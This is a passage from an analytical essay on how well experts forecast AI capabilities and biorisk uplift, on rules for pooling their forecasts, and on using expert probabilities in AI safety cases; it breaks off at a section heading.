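Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. These are the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
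| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The forecast for the internet-only group may have been reasonable. If the true rate were 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would still succeed about 9% of the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain the error for the group with AI. If the true rate were 27%, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed in about one in a million trials, and even at the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen only 0.4% of the time.

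Forecasters were less clearly wrong about the ratio between the groups' success rates. The overall medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The observed ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have doubled novices' chances without the trial showing it. The results do rule out an increase of 15 percentage points, since a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of nine points to a gain of six. When few people succeed in either group, a trial with 150 participants will usually miss a real doubling, and experts forecasting when a trial will first show one should allow for this.

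The differences between the groups of forecasters are also uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found p-values of 0.065 for the AI forecast and 0.179 for the internet-only one. Comparing superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. None of these differences is significant at the usual 0.05 level. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. They call the ordering robust, which seems too strong if it could change in nearly a quarter of the samples.

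The researchers also gave each person a quantile score on 12 questions with known answers. The 15 best forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If scores were unrelated to profession, the chance of having no virologist among the 15 would be only about 1.5%. This is stronger evidence than the p-values, although looking for a surprising pattern after seeing the results makes finding one more likely.

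### Accuracy on the trial and views on outbreaks

Many specialists think that practical laboratory skill is the main obstacle for an amateur who wants to make a weapon, so forecasters who overestimated the novices might also think an outbreak more likely. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3% for all 77 forecasters and 0.18% for the 15 most accurate. This difference is small compared with the spread within each group, where the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of more than 70.

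Learning the result had a modest effect too. When 65 of the forecasters answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters did treat the trial as relevant, since their median estimate would be 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without.

They changed their forecasts of the trial itself much more. A few months earlier they had expected 27%, but they now expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%, close to a trial result that depended on four participants. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, about a third of trials this size would differ from it by more than three points by chance.

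### A virology test that AI passed years early

Forecasts in an earlier study erred in the opposite direction. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They first answered without conditions, then assuming that AI had reached each of 13 levels of performance.

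The median expert's unconditional estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if developers also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen orders and customers.

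Most participants expected AI to match the top team on the virology test only after 2030. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably reached another of the 13 levels, on long-form questions about biological threats.

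The 77 forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed after April 2025, when o3 had already passed the test, gave a median epidemic risk of 0.3%. That shows no sign of the fivefold rise, from 0.3% to 1.5%, that the earlier conditional forecast implied. The comparison isn't a direct test, because this was a different panel and its event was slightly broader. Perhaps a hypothetical capability seems more dangerous than one that already exists and has not yet caused a disaster. An organiser who relies on conditional forecasts should therefore ask again when the condition comes true.

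### Benchmarks and revenue

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers a larger set of scored questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks, and the table gives the probabilities that the forecasters had put on what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
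|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' figures give an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' figures give 0.58. Both are far worse than the score of 0.25 from always answering 50%, so the simple rule for turning Brier scores into weights would give neither group any weight.

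By contrast, both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts' error was again larger. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The typical participant was no more accurate than a rule that assumes no change or one that extends the current trend.

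More recent forecasts were mixed on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, made predictions for the end of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected quantile forecasts from 339 experts. Todd (2026) compared forecasts by that panel and others with outcomes as of October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

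| Quantity | Median or typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
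| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026.

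Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number between the old trend and the new one. He also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, moving from 2% to 4% is as large a step as from 10% to 20%.

His review probably exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. A forecast for the end of 2026 or 2030 can be resolved by October 2026 only if AI has already passed it. Questions on which AI is behind the forecast are still open, so they can't yet count against people who expected fast progress. The biorisk study has the same problem, because 11 of its 13 capabilities don't yet have a date. The tournament's benchmark questions and the survey for 2025 avoid it because they had fixed deadlines.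 The forecasts for 2025, which came from people who mostly expected very fast progress, were also the most accurate.

### Too slow on tests, too high on the trial

Forecasters tended to underestimate AI's test scores but overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. When Parry and colleagues ran their survey, AI was already outperforming virologists on written questions. Both errors would make sense if forecasters knew this and assumed that people could turn the same knowledge into laboratory results. The novices struggled to do so. For the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

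Forecasters have underestimated some practical effects of AI. They were far too low on revenue, and also too low on the share of work that people do with AI, which Todd puts at 5.7% at the end of 2025 against a typical forecast of 4%. The evidence that they overestimated uplift comes from one trial of one kind of work, with models from mid-2025 that developers have since far surpassed, so it does not show that forecasters overestimate practical effects in general.

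The trial may also understate what those models could do for a more skilful user. A researcher who worked on it reported that 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped them diagnose failed experiments (METR, 2026). Outsiders may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

A developer's own risk rating makes a poor seed question compared with the result of a trial. The median respondent in the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" that year, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that forecasters underestimated how much AI helps novices. But a company can choose the higher rating as a precaution, so a forecaster's accuracy on this question depends partly on how well they understand the company.

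### Whether a good record carries over

In 2025, choosing forecasters for the laboratory trial by their record on the tournament's four AI benchmarks would have favoured domain experts over superforecasters, but the experts' forecast for the trial was less accurate. Experts in the tournament had given what happened on the benchmarks an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. For novices with AI in the trial, the median forecast was 40% among biosecurity experts and virologists together and 16% among superforecasters, and the result was 5.2%.

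These were different people, and the tournament's AI experts were not virologists, so the comparison doesn't show that individuals who do well on benchmarks do badly on uplift. Researchers would have to score the same people on both to find that out. But the comparison gives an organiser no reason to assume that skill carries over, and it might not. Superforecasters tended to expect less change than experts did on AI benchmarks, climate technology and novices in a laboratory. This tendency lowered their scores on AI benchmarks and raised them on the other two subjects. A score based on only one of these subjects may mainly measure whether a person's general tendency to expect more or less change happened to be right for that subject.

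The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had close to zero correlation with beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. Giving accurate short-term forecasters more weight would therefore barely change the panel's forecast. Those forecasters may still be better at judging long-term risks, but nobody knows the right answers yet. Accuracy also had little relation to expected timelines in the 2025 survey. People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later.

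An organiser can test the assumption on her own panel before relying on it. She can set the weights using the benchmark seeds and see whether they improve the combined forecast on the uplift seeds, then do the reverse. If the weights don't help, she should use separate weights for the two subjects, or equal weights where she has too few seeds.

### Choosing seed questions

In their guide to the IDEA protocol, Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to choose seed questions that resemble the questions of interest and whose answers the experts don't know. For a panel on biological weapons, questions about the results of an unpublished laboratory trial meet both conditions. Such trials are rare. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and developers released four leading models during it.

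A single trial can supply many questions, but their answers tend to be correlated. If novices are clumsier than expected, they will do worse on every task. Suppose the scores on any two of Parry and colleagues' 12 questions had a correlation of 0.5. Averaging all 12 would then reduce the effect of luck only about as much as averaging two independent questions (12 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 1.8).

The classical model handles linked seeds especially badly because its calibration score assumes that seeds are independent. In the extreme case, 12 answers always rise and fall together, so they all land in the same one of an expert's four ranges. Even if that is one of the two central ranges and the expert is perfectly calibrated, she scores about 0.0003, close to the score of the badly overconfident expert with ten seeds.

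Having many forecasters doesn't solve this problem. Respondents to the 2025 survey could add 80% intervals to their predictions, and about 77% of the 906 valid intervals contained the actual outcome. That is close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters, but all 906 intervals depend on the same seven outcomes. The hit rate was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 58% for revenue, so the same people could have had a much lower overall rate on a different set of seven questions. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid interval for any question, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

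Seeds also need a settled answer. Epoch AI changed the result for one computer-use benchmark from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. A question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion never resolved, because the company dropped the category. In a small trial, the answer can depend on one person. In one such trial, the AI group's result was 5.2%, which fell below the range of a forecaster whose 5% quantile was 6%. One more success would have raised the result to 6.5% and put it within her range.

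Seed questions about AI also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that models soon approach perfect scores on most multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Once they do, everyone makes the same forecast, and the question can't distinguish between forecasters. Old scores can also penalise people who have since learned from their mistakes. Todd had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. An organiser should therefore write seed questions with deadlines a few months away, score them only at those deadlines, and give recent results more weight than old ones.

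For a panel on AI and biological weapons, she might combine two or three results from an unpublished trial with questions about how outside testers will rate the next model, how many synthetic-DNA orders a screening exercise will catch, and how long a developer's safeguards will withstand expert attack. These outcomes have partly different causes, and all are more directly related to the threat than a mathematics score is.

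### Short cognitive tests

An organiser who can't wait even a few months could give the panel a reasoning test instead. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 170 people take a set of these tests and forecast 15 quantities in economics, politics and entertainment by giving quantiles. The full set took about 103 minutes, and its scores correlated at 0.70 with forecasting accuracy. For a selection that took 17 minutes, the correlation was 0.61.

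Some of the most useful tests take only two or three minutes. One measures *denominator neglect*, the tendency to prefer nine chances in 100 to one in ten because nine is the larger number. Another, the cognitive reflection test, uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a second study with 1,194 people and 36 forecasting questions, the correlation for the full set was 0.67, so the first result was not due to chance in a small sample.

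These correlations are about as high as the correlation Zhu and colleagues found between the same people's quantile forecasts on two occasions. They may be this high partly because the tests identify people who have trouble with fractions and so fill in the quantile boxes wrongly.

The tests would be less useful on a panel of specialists. They distinguish weak forecasters from average ones better than they rank strong ones. The participants also came from Facebook advertisements or similar sources, whereas 78% of the experts in the biorisk study had doctorates. If ability varied half as much on an expert panel, the standard correction for a narrower range would reduce the correlation between scores and accuracy from 0.61 to about 0.36. The scores would then account for about 13% of the variation in accuracy, too little to justify giving forecasters very different weights.

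Merkle and colleagues also haven't tested whether the scores predict accuracy about AI. A reasoning test can't show whether someone tends to expect fast or slow progress, or whether they know how often a cell culture fails. The organiser could still use the 17-minute selection to find panellists who need practice with quantiles before they answer the main questions.

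## Combining forecasts

Even well-chosen experts give different answers, but a safety plan usually needs a single forecast, so the analyst has to combine the answers by some rule. Different rules can turn the same answers into forecasts years apart. Most rules let the analyst weight experts by performance, but the examples below weight them equally to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The pooling rules

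The *linear pool* is the average of the experts' probabilities for the same event. If one expert gives 20% and another gives 40%, the pooled forecast is 30%. *Quantile averaging* averages the experts' values at the same probability level, so medians of 2030 and 2040 become a pooled median of 2035. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes the linear pool as vertical averaging and quantile averaging as horizontal averaging. These are the directions in which each method averages the experts' curves on a graph with dates on the horizontal axis and cumulative probability on the vertical axis.

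The *median* is the middle answer. With an odd number of experts, taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median date for each probability. On a panel of five, for example, the median probability reaches 50% when the third expert's forecast does, which is also the median of the five 50% dates. With an even number, analysts usually average the two middle answers, so the two methods can give different curves.

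To take the *geometric mean of odds*, the analyst converts each expert's probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n experts, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. The *logarithmic pool*, a version for probability bins, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities in each bin and rescales the results to add up to 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with three possible outcomes, in which one expert's probabilities are 60%, 36% and 4% and the other's are 75%, 5% and 20%. The logarithmic pool is 75%, 15% and 10%, while the linear pool is 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%.

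*Extremising* moves a pooled probability further from 50%, for example by raising the odds to a power greater than 1.

| Rule | Formats it can use |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | Single probabilities and bins; quantiles and intervals after fitting a curve |
| Median | Single probabilities, bins and quantiles; words from an ordered scale |
| Geometric mean of odds | Single probabilities other than 0% and 100%; bins, as the logarithmic pool |
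| Quantile averaging | Quantiles; intervals at a common confidence level; bins after fitting a curve |
| Extremising | A probability that the analyst has already pooled |

The median is the only one of these rules that can combine words without first turning them into numbers. For example, the median of "unlikely", "unlikely" and "likely" is "unlikely". Quantile averaging has trouble when an expert thinks a threshold might never be crossed. If she gives that a 15% chance, she has no 90% date to average, but the linear pool can still use her probability for any given year.

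### Two experts with rival theories

Suppose two experts forecast when an AI system will cross a capability threshold. Expert A gives the same dates as the forecaster in the laboratory-trial example, and Expert B expects the crossing about a decade later. Assume that each expert's probability rises steadily between her stated dates and that B gives a 2% chance of a crossing by the end of 2031.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Quantile averaging | Linear pool |
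|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | End of 2027 | End of 2036 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2028 |
| 50% date | End of 2029 | End of 2040 | Mid-2035 | About 2036 |
| 90% date | End of 2034 | End of 2050 | End of 2042 | About 2049 |
| Chance by end of 2031 | 66% | 2% | Just under 10% | 34% |

The two pooled medians are close, but the linear pool gives a chance of a crossing by the end of 2031 that is more than three times as high as under quantile averaging. The linear pool averages A's 66% and B's 2% to get 34%. Quantile averaging instead averages the dates by which A and B each put the chance at 10%. That average is mid-2032, so the pooled chance by the end of 2031 is below 10%.

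B's dates show only that she puts the probability of an early crossing below 10%. Not knowing the exact figure hardly affects the linear pool, which must be between 33% and 38%, but the geometric mean of odds could give anything from zero to 32%. It gives 17% if her probability is 2%, and 4% if it is 0.1%.

Which answer is better depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose A thinks existing methods and more computing power will be enough, while B thinks AI still needs a major discovery. If the developer can't tell who is right, the linear pool is the natural choice because it gives each theory an even chance. Quantile averaging produces a compromise that neither theory supports. It puts about 15% on 2035 and 2036 together, although neither expert gives those two years more than 10%.

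The compromise is also dangerous. A developer may want safeguards ready before the chance of a crossing reaches 10%. Quantile averaging reaches 10% in mid-2032, but if A's theory is right, there is a 70% chance that a model will have crossed the threshold by then. The linear pool reaches 10% in mid-2028. Preparing that early may waste money if B is right, but the developer would have planned for both theories.

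Averaging dates makes more sense when the experts share a theory and differ by chance. If two experts extend the same trend but estimate its slope from different sets of models, averaging should cancel some of their errors, and there is no reason to expect the dates to form an early group and a late group.

### The dispute over averaging quantiles

The best-known case for quantile averaging comes from Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They show that averaging quantiles produces the same mean as averaging probabilities (the linear pool), but always a lower variance. In their tests on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was underconfident and when it was overconfident.

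*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that averaging well-calibrated forecasts, as the linear pool does, makes the result too wide, so a narrower forecast can improve on it. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an intuitive reason for the excess width. More disagreement among experts widens the pool, as if it were less accurate, even though combining different views tends to make it more accurate.

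Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, replies that quantile averaging removes too much of the uncertainty. The variance of an equally weighted linear pool has two parts:

variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means

A linear pool's variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. Quantile averaging leaves out the variance of the means, and the result never has a higher variance than the experts' average. Suppose two experts' forecasts are bell curves, each with a standard deviation of three years, and their means are ten years apart. The linear pool has a variance of 9 + 25 = 34, which is a standard deviation of 5.8 years. If the means were 20 years apart, its standard deviation would be 10.4 years. Quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of three years however far apart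 the means are.

Cooke tested the rules on the 580 seed questions from the same 49 panels that he and his colleagues had used to test performance weights. The table counts the panels in which a rule's calibration score was so low that a well-calibrated forecaster would score that badly less than 5% or 0.1% of the time:

| | Below 5% | Below 0.1% | Average calibration score | Average informativeness |
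|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 28 | 15 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Performance weights | 3 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.01 |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would fall below 5% in two or three of 49 panels by chance, and the linear pool's result is close to that. Quantile averaging fell below 5% in more than half of the panels. The figures for performance weights are biased in their favor, because Cooke scored them on the same seed questions used to set the weights. The comparison between the first two rows is fair, because neither rule uses the answers.

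The average doesn't show how much results varied between panels. In one panel on oil, quantile averaging had a calibration score of about two in ten billion, while the linear pool scored 0.88. In a panel on food and Brexit, quantile averaging scored 0.71 and the linear pool 0.11. Cooke found no feature of a panel, such as its number of experts, that reliably predicted when quantile averaging would fail. Its success depends on the true values, which an organiser can't know beforehand.

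Both sets of results can be right because the experts were different. Economists who regularly forecast inflation from the same published data probably share most of their assumptions. Most of the experts in Cooke's panels had failed the usual calibration test. When individual forecasts are too narrow, the extra width of a linear pool helps correct them, while quantile averaging keeps the combined forecast narrow. The economists also answered in probability bins, so how confident they appeared depended partly on the width of the bins.

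A panel on dangerous AI capabilities looks more like Cooke's panels. Its experts may hold rival theories, and they have had little feedback on such forecasts. The linear pool is therefore the safer default. However, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, call the evidence mixed and consider quantile averaging a reasonable option because it is simple. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* proposes a compromise that averages the curves at an angle between vertical and horizontal. Choosing a good angle requires a record of past forecasts, which a panel on AI capabilities may not have.

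Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for *interpolation*, which means estimating a forecast between two others. In his example, experts forecast how far a pollutant spreads sideways at 10 km and 20 km from its source, and the analyst needs a forecast for 15 km. A linear pool could give a more uncertain forecast for 15 km than for 20 km, even though uncertainty grows with distance. An analyst could use quantile averaging in the same way to estimate cyberattack damage at one level of AI ability from an expert's forecasts for a lower and a higher level.

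### Pooling small probabilities

The choice between the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds matters most when one probability is very small. Adamczewski gives the first two of these examples:

| Experts' probabilities | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 0.001% and 10% | 5.0005% | 0.1% |

If one expert forecasts 10% and the other's forecast falls from 1% to 0.001%, the linear pool barely changes, because the 10% accounts for almost all of the total. The geometric mean falls by a factor of about 30. If the second expert's forecast is low because she knows of a safeguard that would stop nearly every attack, most of that information is lost in the linear pool.

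But the low number may also come from overconfidence or from the answer format. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, a different questionnaire lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from AI by a factor of 600,000. The geometric mean would carry much of such an error into the pooled forecast. It would also be 0% if a single panellist answered 0%, whatever the others answered.

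*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool for someone who trusts the experts but doesn't know which one to believe. The argument is strongest when a decision depends on expected harm. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people, another gives 0.1%, and each is equally likely to be right. The expected number of deaths is then 50,500, which matches the linear pool's 5.05%. The geometric mean implies about 10,000.

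The linear pool has the opposite weakness, because a single alarmed expert can keep the forecast high. If one of ten panellists says 50% and the other nine say zero, the pooled forecast is still 5%. For a catastrophic risk, an organiser should usually accept this but find out whether the 50% comes from evidence or a misunderstanding.

### When to extremise

Suppose two experts start at 50% and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%, or odds of 2.33. Someone who has both pieces should multiply the odds, which gives 5.44, or 84%. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both stay at 70%. Squaring the pooled odds gives the right answer here, but if both experts had seen the same evidence, 70% would have been correct.

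*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 pooling methods on up to three sets of forecasts, two about world events and one about whether scientific findings would replicate. An extremised average was the best, or close to it, on most measures, while the plain average and the median were often among the worst. But the differences were small, and the Brier scores of the best and worst methods were never more than 0.04 apart. The researchers had also tuned the extremising to the known outcomes, an advantage that a panel forecasting the future can't have.

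Extremising helps when the average forecast is usually on the correct side of 50%, as it was at least 84% of the time in these data. It is a poor choice for rare disasters. The formula that Hanea and colleagues used for the replication forecasts suited questions where about half the findings had replicated, but a safety team that used it would lower a 30% forecast to 6% and a 10% forecast to about 0.01%. AI specialists also tend to share much of their evidence, which further weakens the case for extremising.

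### Pooling the AI researcher survey again

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI shows how such choices affect a published forecast. Grace and colleagues had combined the respondents' fitted curves with a linear pool. Adamczewski used more flexible curves, took the median, and merged the questions about tasks and occupations. These are the resulting dates:

| Analysis | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
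|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The choice of curve to fit to each respondent's answers mattered least. The original analysis used gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable parameters and so can't generally match three answers. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski's curves pass through all three points, but using them hardly changed the pooled forecast, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

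The headline 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073. Most of this shift probably comes from merging two questions with very different answers, one about tasks and one about occupations, rather than from using the median. When Adamczewski applied his methods to each question separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the original ones. The pooling rule had more effect on the spread. The gap between the 20% and 80% dates is 55 years in his merged forecast, compared with 79 years for tasks and 792 for occupations in the original analysis.

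The median narrows the forecast because it ignores how extreme the answers on either side are. Many respondents put the probability of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, and many others put it near 100%. A linear pool of two such groups stays near the middle for decades, while the median can rise quickly once slightly more than half the respondents are in the high group. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether it is taken over dates or probabilities.

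He could not use the geometric mean of odds, because for nearly every year some respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. A single 0% or 100% forces the result to that value, and if both occur the result is undefined. Computer arithmetic also adds a bias, because software can store 0.000000000000000001 but rounds the equally extreme probability near 1 to exactly 1. Better software could fix that bias, but it would not help with the many answers of 0% or 100% that respondents typed themselves.

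An analyst can replace extreme answers with less extreme ones, but the choice of replacement affects the result. Suppose nine experts say 30% and one says 0%. Replacing the zero with 1% gives a geometric mean of 23%. Replacing it with 0.01% gives 16%, and with one in a million it gives 10%. The linear pool is 27% and needs no replacement. In the survey, the geometric mean roughly matched the linear pool only when Adamczewski raised every answer below 10% to 10% and lowered every answer above 90% to 90%.

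Averaging the dates doesn't work either, because a few enormous answers would dominate the result.

### Discussion before pooling

Experts can often tell whether an unusual forecast comes from an informed minority or a typing error, which cannot be determined by a pooling rule. This is one reason to use a Delphi study or the IDEA protocol, in which experts see one another's reasons and can revise their answers before the analyst combines them.

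*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a study in which people forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Of the 76 who completed the first round, 58 stayed for the second, and 45 of those changed at least one estimate. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count, on average, in a two-minute survey of a particular reef, and the true figure was 0.14. One participant entered 60, realised the mistake during the discussion, and changed it to 0.6. In a group of ten, this correction alone lowers the average by almost six.

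Another participant had been wrong about where the reef was and lowered their best guess to 4, which was still far too high. First-round answers to two other questions had varied widely because the wording was ambiguous, so the facilitator clarified both questions before the discussion began. Experts forecasting a capability threshold could easily make similar mistakes, for example by assuming different levels of skill for the "novice" whom AI is supposed to help.

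Discussion can also lead to *herding*, in which experts move their answers towards the group's to avoid standing out. Jiang and colleagues recommend hiding names so that senior experts' answers don't carry extra authority, and having a facilitator stop confident speakers from dominating. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* explains that the IDEA protocol keeps the experts' final answers separate partly to limit groupthink.

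Herding is particularly harmful to the linear pool because the pool's width depends on how much the experts disagree. In the bell-curve example, if discussion brings the experts' means from ten years apart to four, the pool's standard deviation falls from 5.8 years to 3.6. The narrower forecast is an improvement if the experts exchanged useful evidence, but it is overconfident if they converged only because they were uncomfortable disagreeing. The final answers look the same in both cases.

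An organiser can look for herding by keeping both rounds of answers and asking everyone who changes a forecast to name the argument that persuaded them. On a large panel, she could also show half the experts only their colleagues' reasons and the other half only their colleagues' numbers. If the experts who saw only numbers converge as much as those who saw only reasons, the arguments probably didn't cause the convergence.

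The choice of rule also matters after a discussion. Hanea and colleagues suggest that someone who has heard the objections and still disagrees may have a good reason. The median gives that person's forecast very little influence, however extreme it is, so it may remove useful information along with the mistakes.

### Publishing the spread

A pooled forecast of 34% for the end of 2031 could come from Experts A and B, who say 66% and 2%, or from two experts who both say 34%. The best response is different in each case, because only A and B disagree. With them, the developer should look for evidence that would show whose theory is right, such as whether the next model improves as much as A expects.

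Some common summaries of group forecasts don't show how uncertain or divided the forecasters were. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the previous year's group forecast as a single number, the median of each person's median. Graphs in the original survey papers included a 95% band, but it showed how precisely the researchers had estimated the average curve, not how far apart the respondents were. With thousands of respondents, such a band can be narrow even when opinions differ widely.

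Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of the individual forecasts around the pooled curve, and he is more confident in this change than in any other. For automation by 2048, his pooled forecast is 20%, but the middle half of respondents ranges from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the pooled figure is 80% and the range is 25% to 100%. Part of this spread comes from differences in question format and wording, which is another reason to show it.

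For a panel of ten, publishing every answer would be better still, because a range covering the middle half of the answers could leave out the only two experts who expect the capability threshold to be crossed next year. An organiser can remove the names and list each expert's quantiles beside a short summary of their reasons.

Analysts sometimes need a single combined forecast. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on medical statistics, points out that a larger model may need one distribution as an input, because testing every combination of expert views and other assumptions would take too long. The analyst can still run the model with the pooled forecast, then again with the forecasts of the experts who expect the capability earliest and latest. If the recommended safeguards are the same each time, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.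 If they differ, decision-makers need to know that the decision depends on which expert they believe.

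## Expert estimates in safety cases

Before releasing a model, a developer may have to show that the release is acceptably safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument for such a claim, supported by evidence. Where tests can't settle part of the argument, experts have to estimate how likely that part is to be true. An analyst then combines the estimates, often by multiplying them, so modest errors in each can produce a large error in the conclusion.

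### From a top claim to an expert's probability

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The template's top claim is that deploying the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This rests on two sub-claims. The first is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

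Nobody can test a model on attacks that don't exist yet, so the second sub-claim depends on a fast response. In the researchers' hypothetical version, the developer argues that it would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to revise the safety case within five days, and the company to switch the system off within one more day.

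Each of these claims needs evidence and a *side-claim* explaining why the evidence is relevant. For the last claim, the evidence is a successful test of the shutdown procedure, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. Another side-claim is that the three stages follow one another without delay. This small part of the safety case therefore has seven places where someone could be wrong.

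Experts estimate P(C | E), the probability that claim C is true given evidence E, for the claims at the bottom of the argument. Sometimes this probability is obvious, as when the claim is that a model scored below a certain level on a test and the score was recorded. But a successful shutdown drill doesn't settle whether executives would switch off a profitable product, so someone has to forecast what they would do.

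An expert can give a high P(C | E) even when the evidence is weak. If she would have said 90% before the drill and says 92% after it, the claim rests mainly on what she already believed. Asking for her probability before and after she sees the evidence would show how much the evidence changed it.

### How doubts add up

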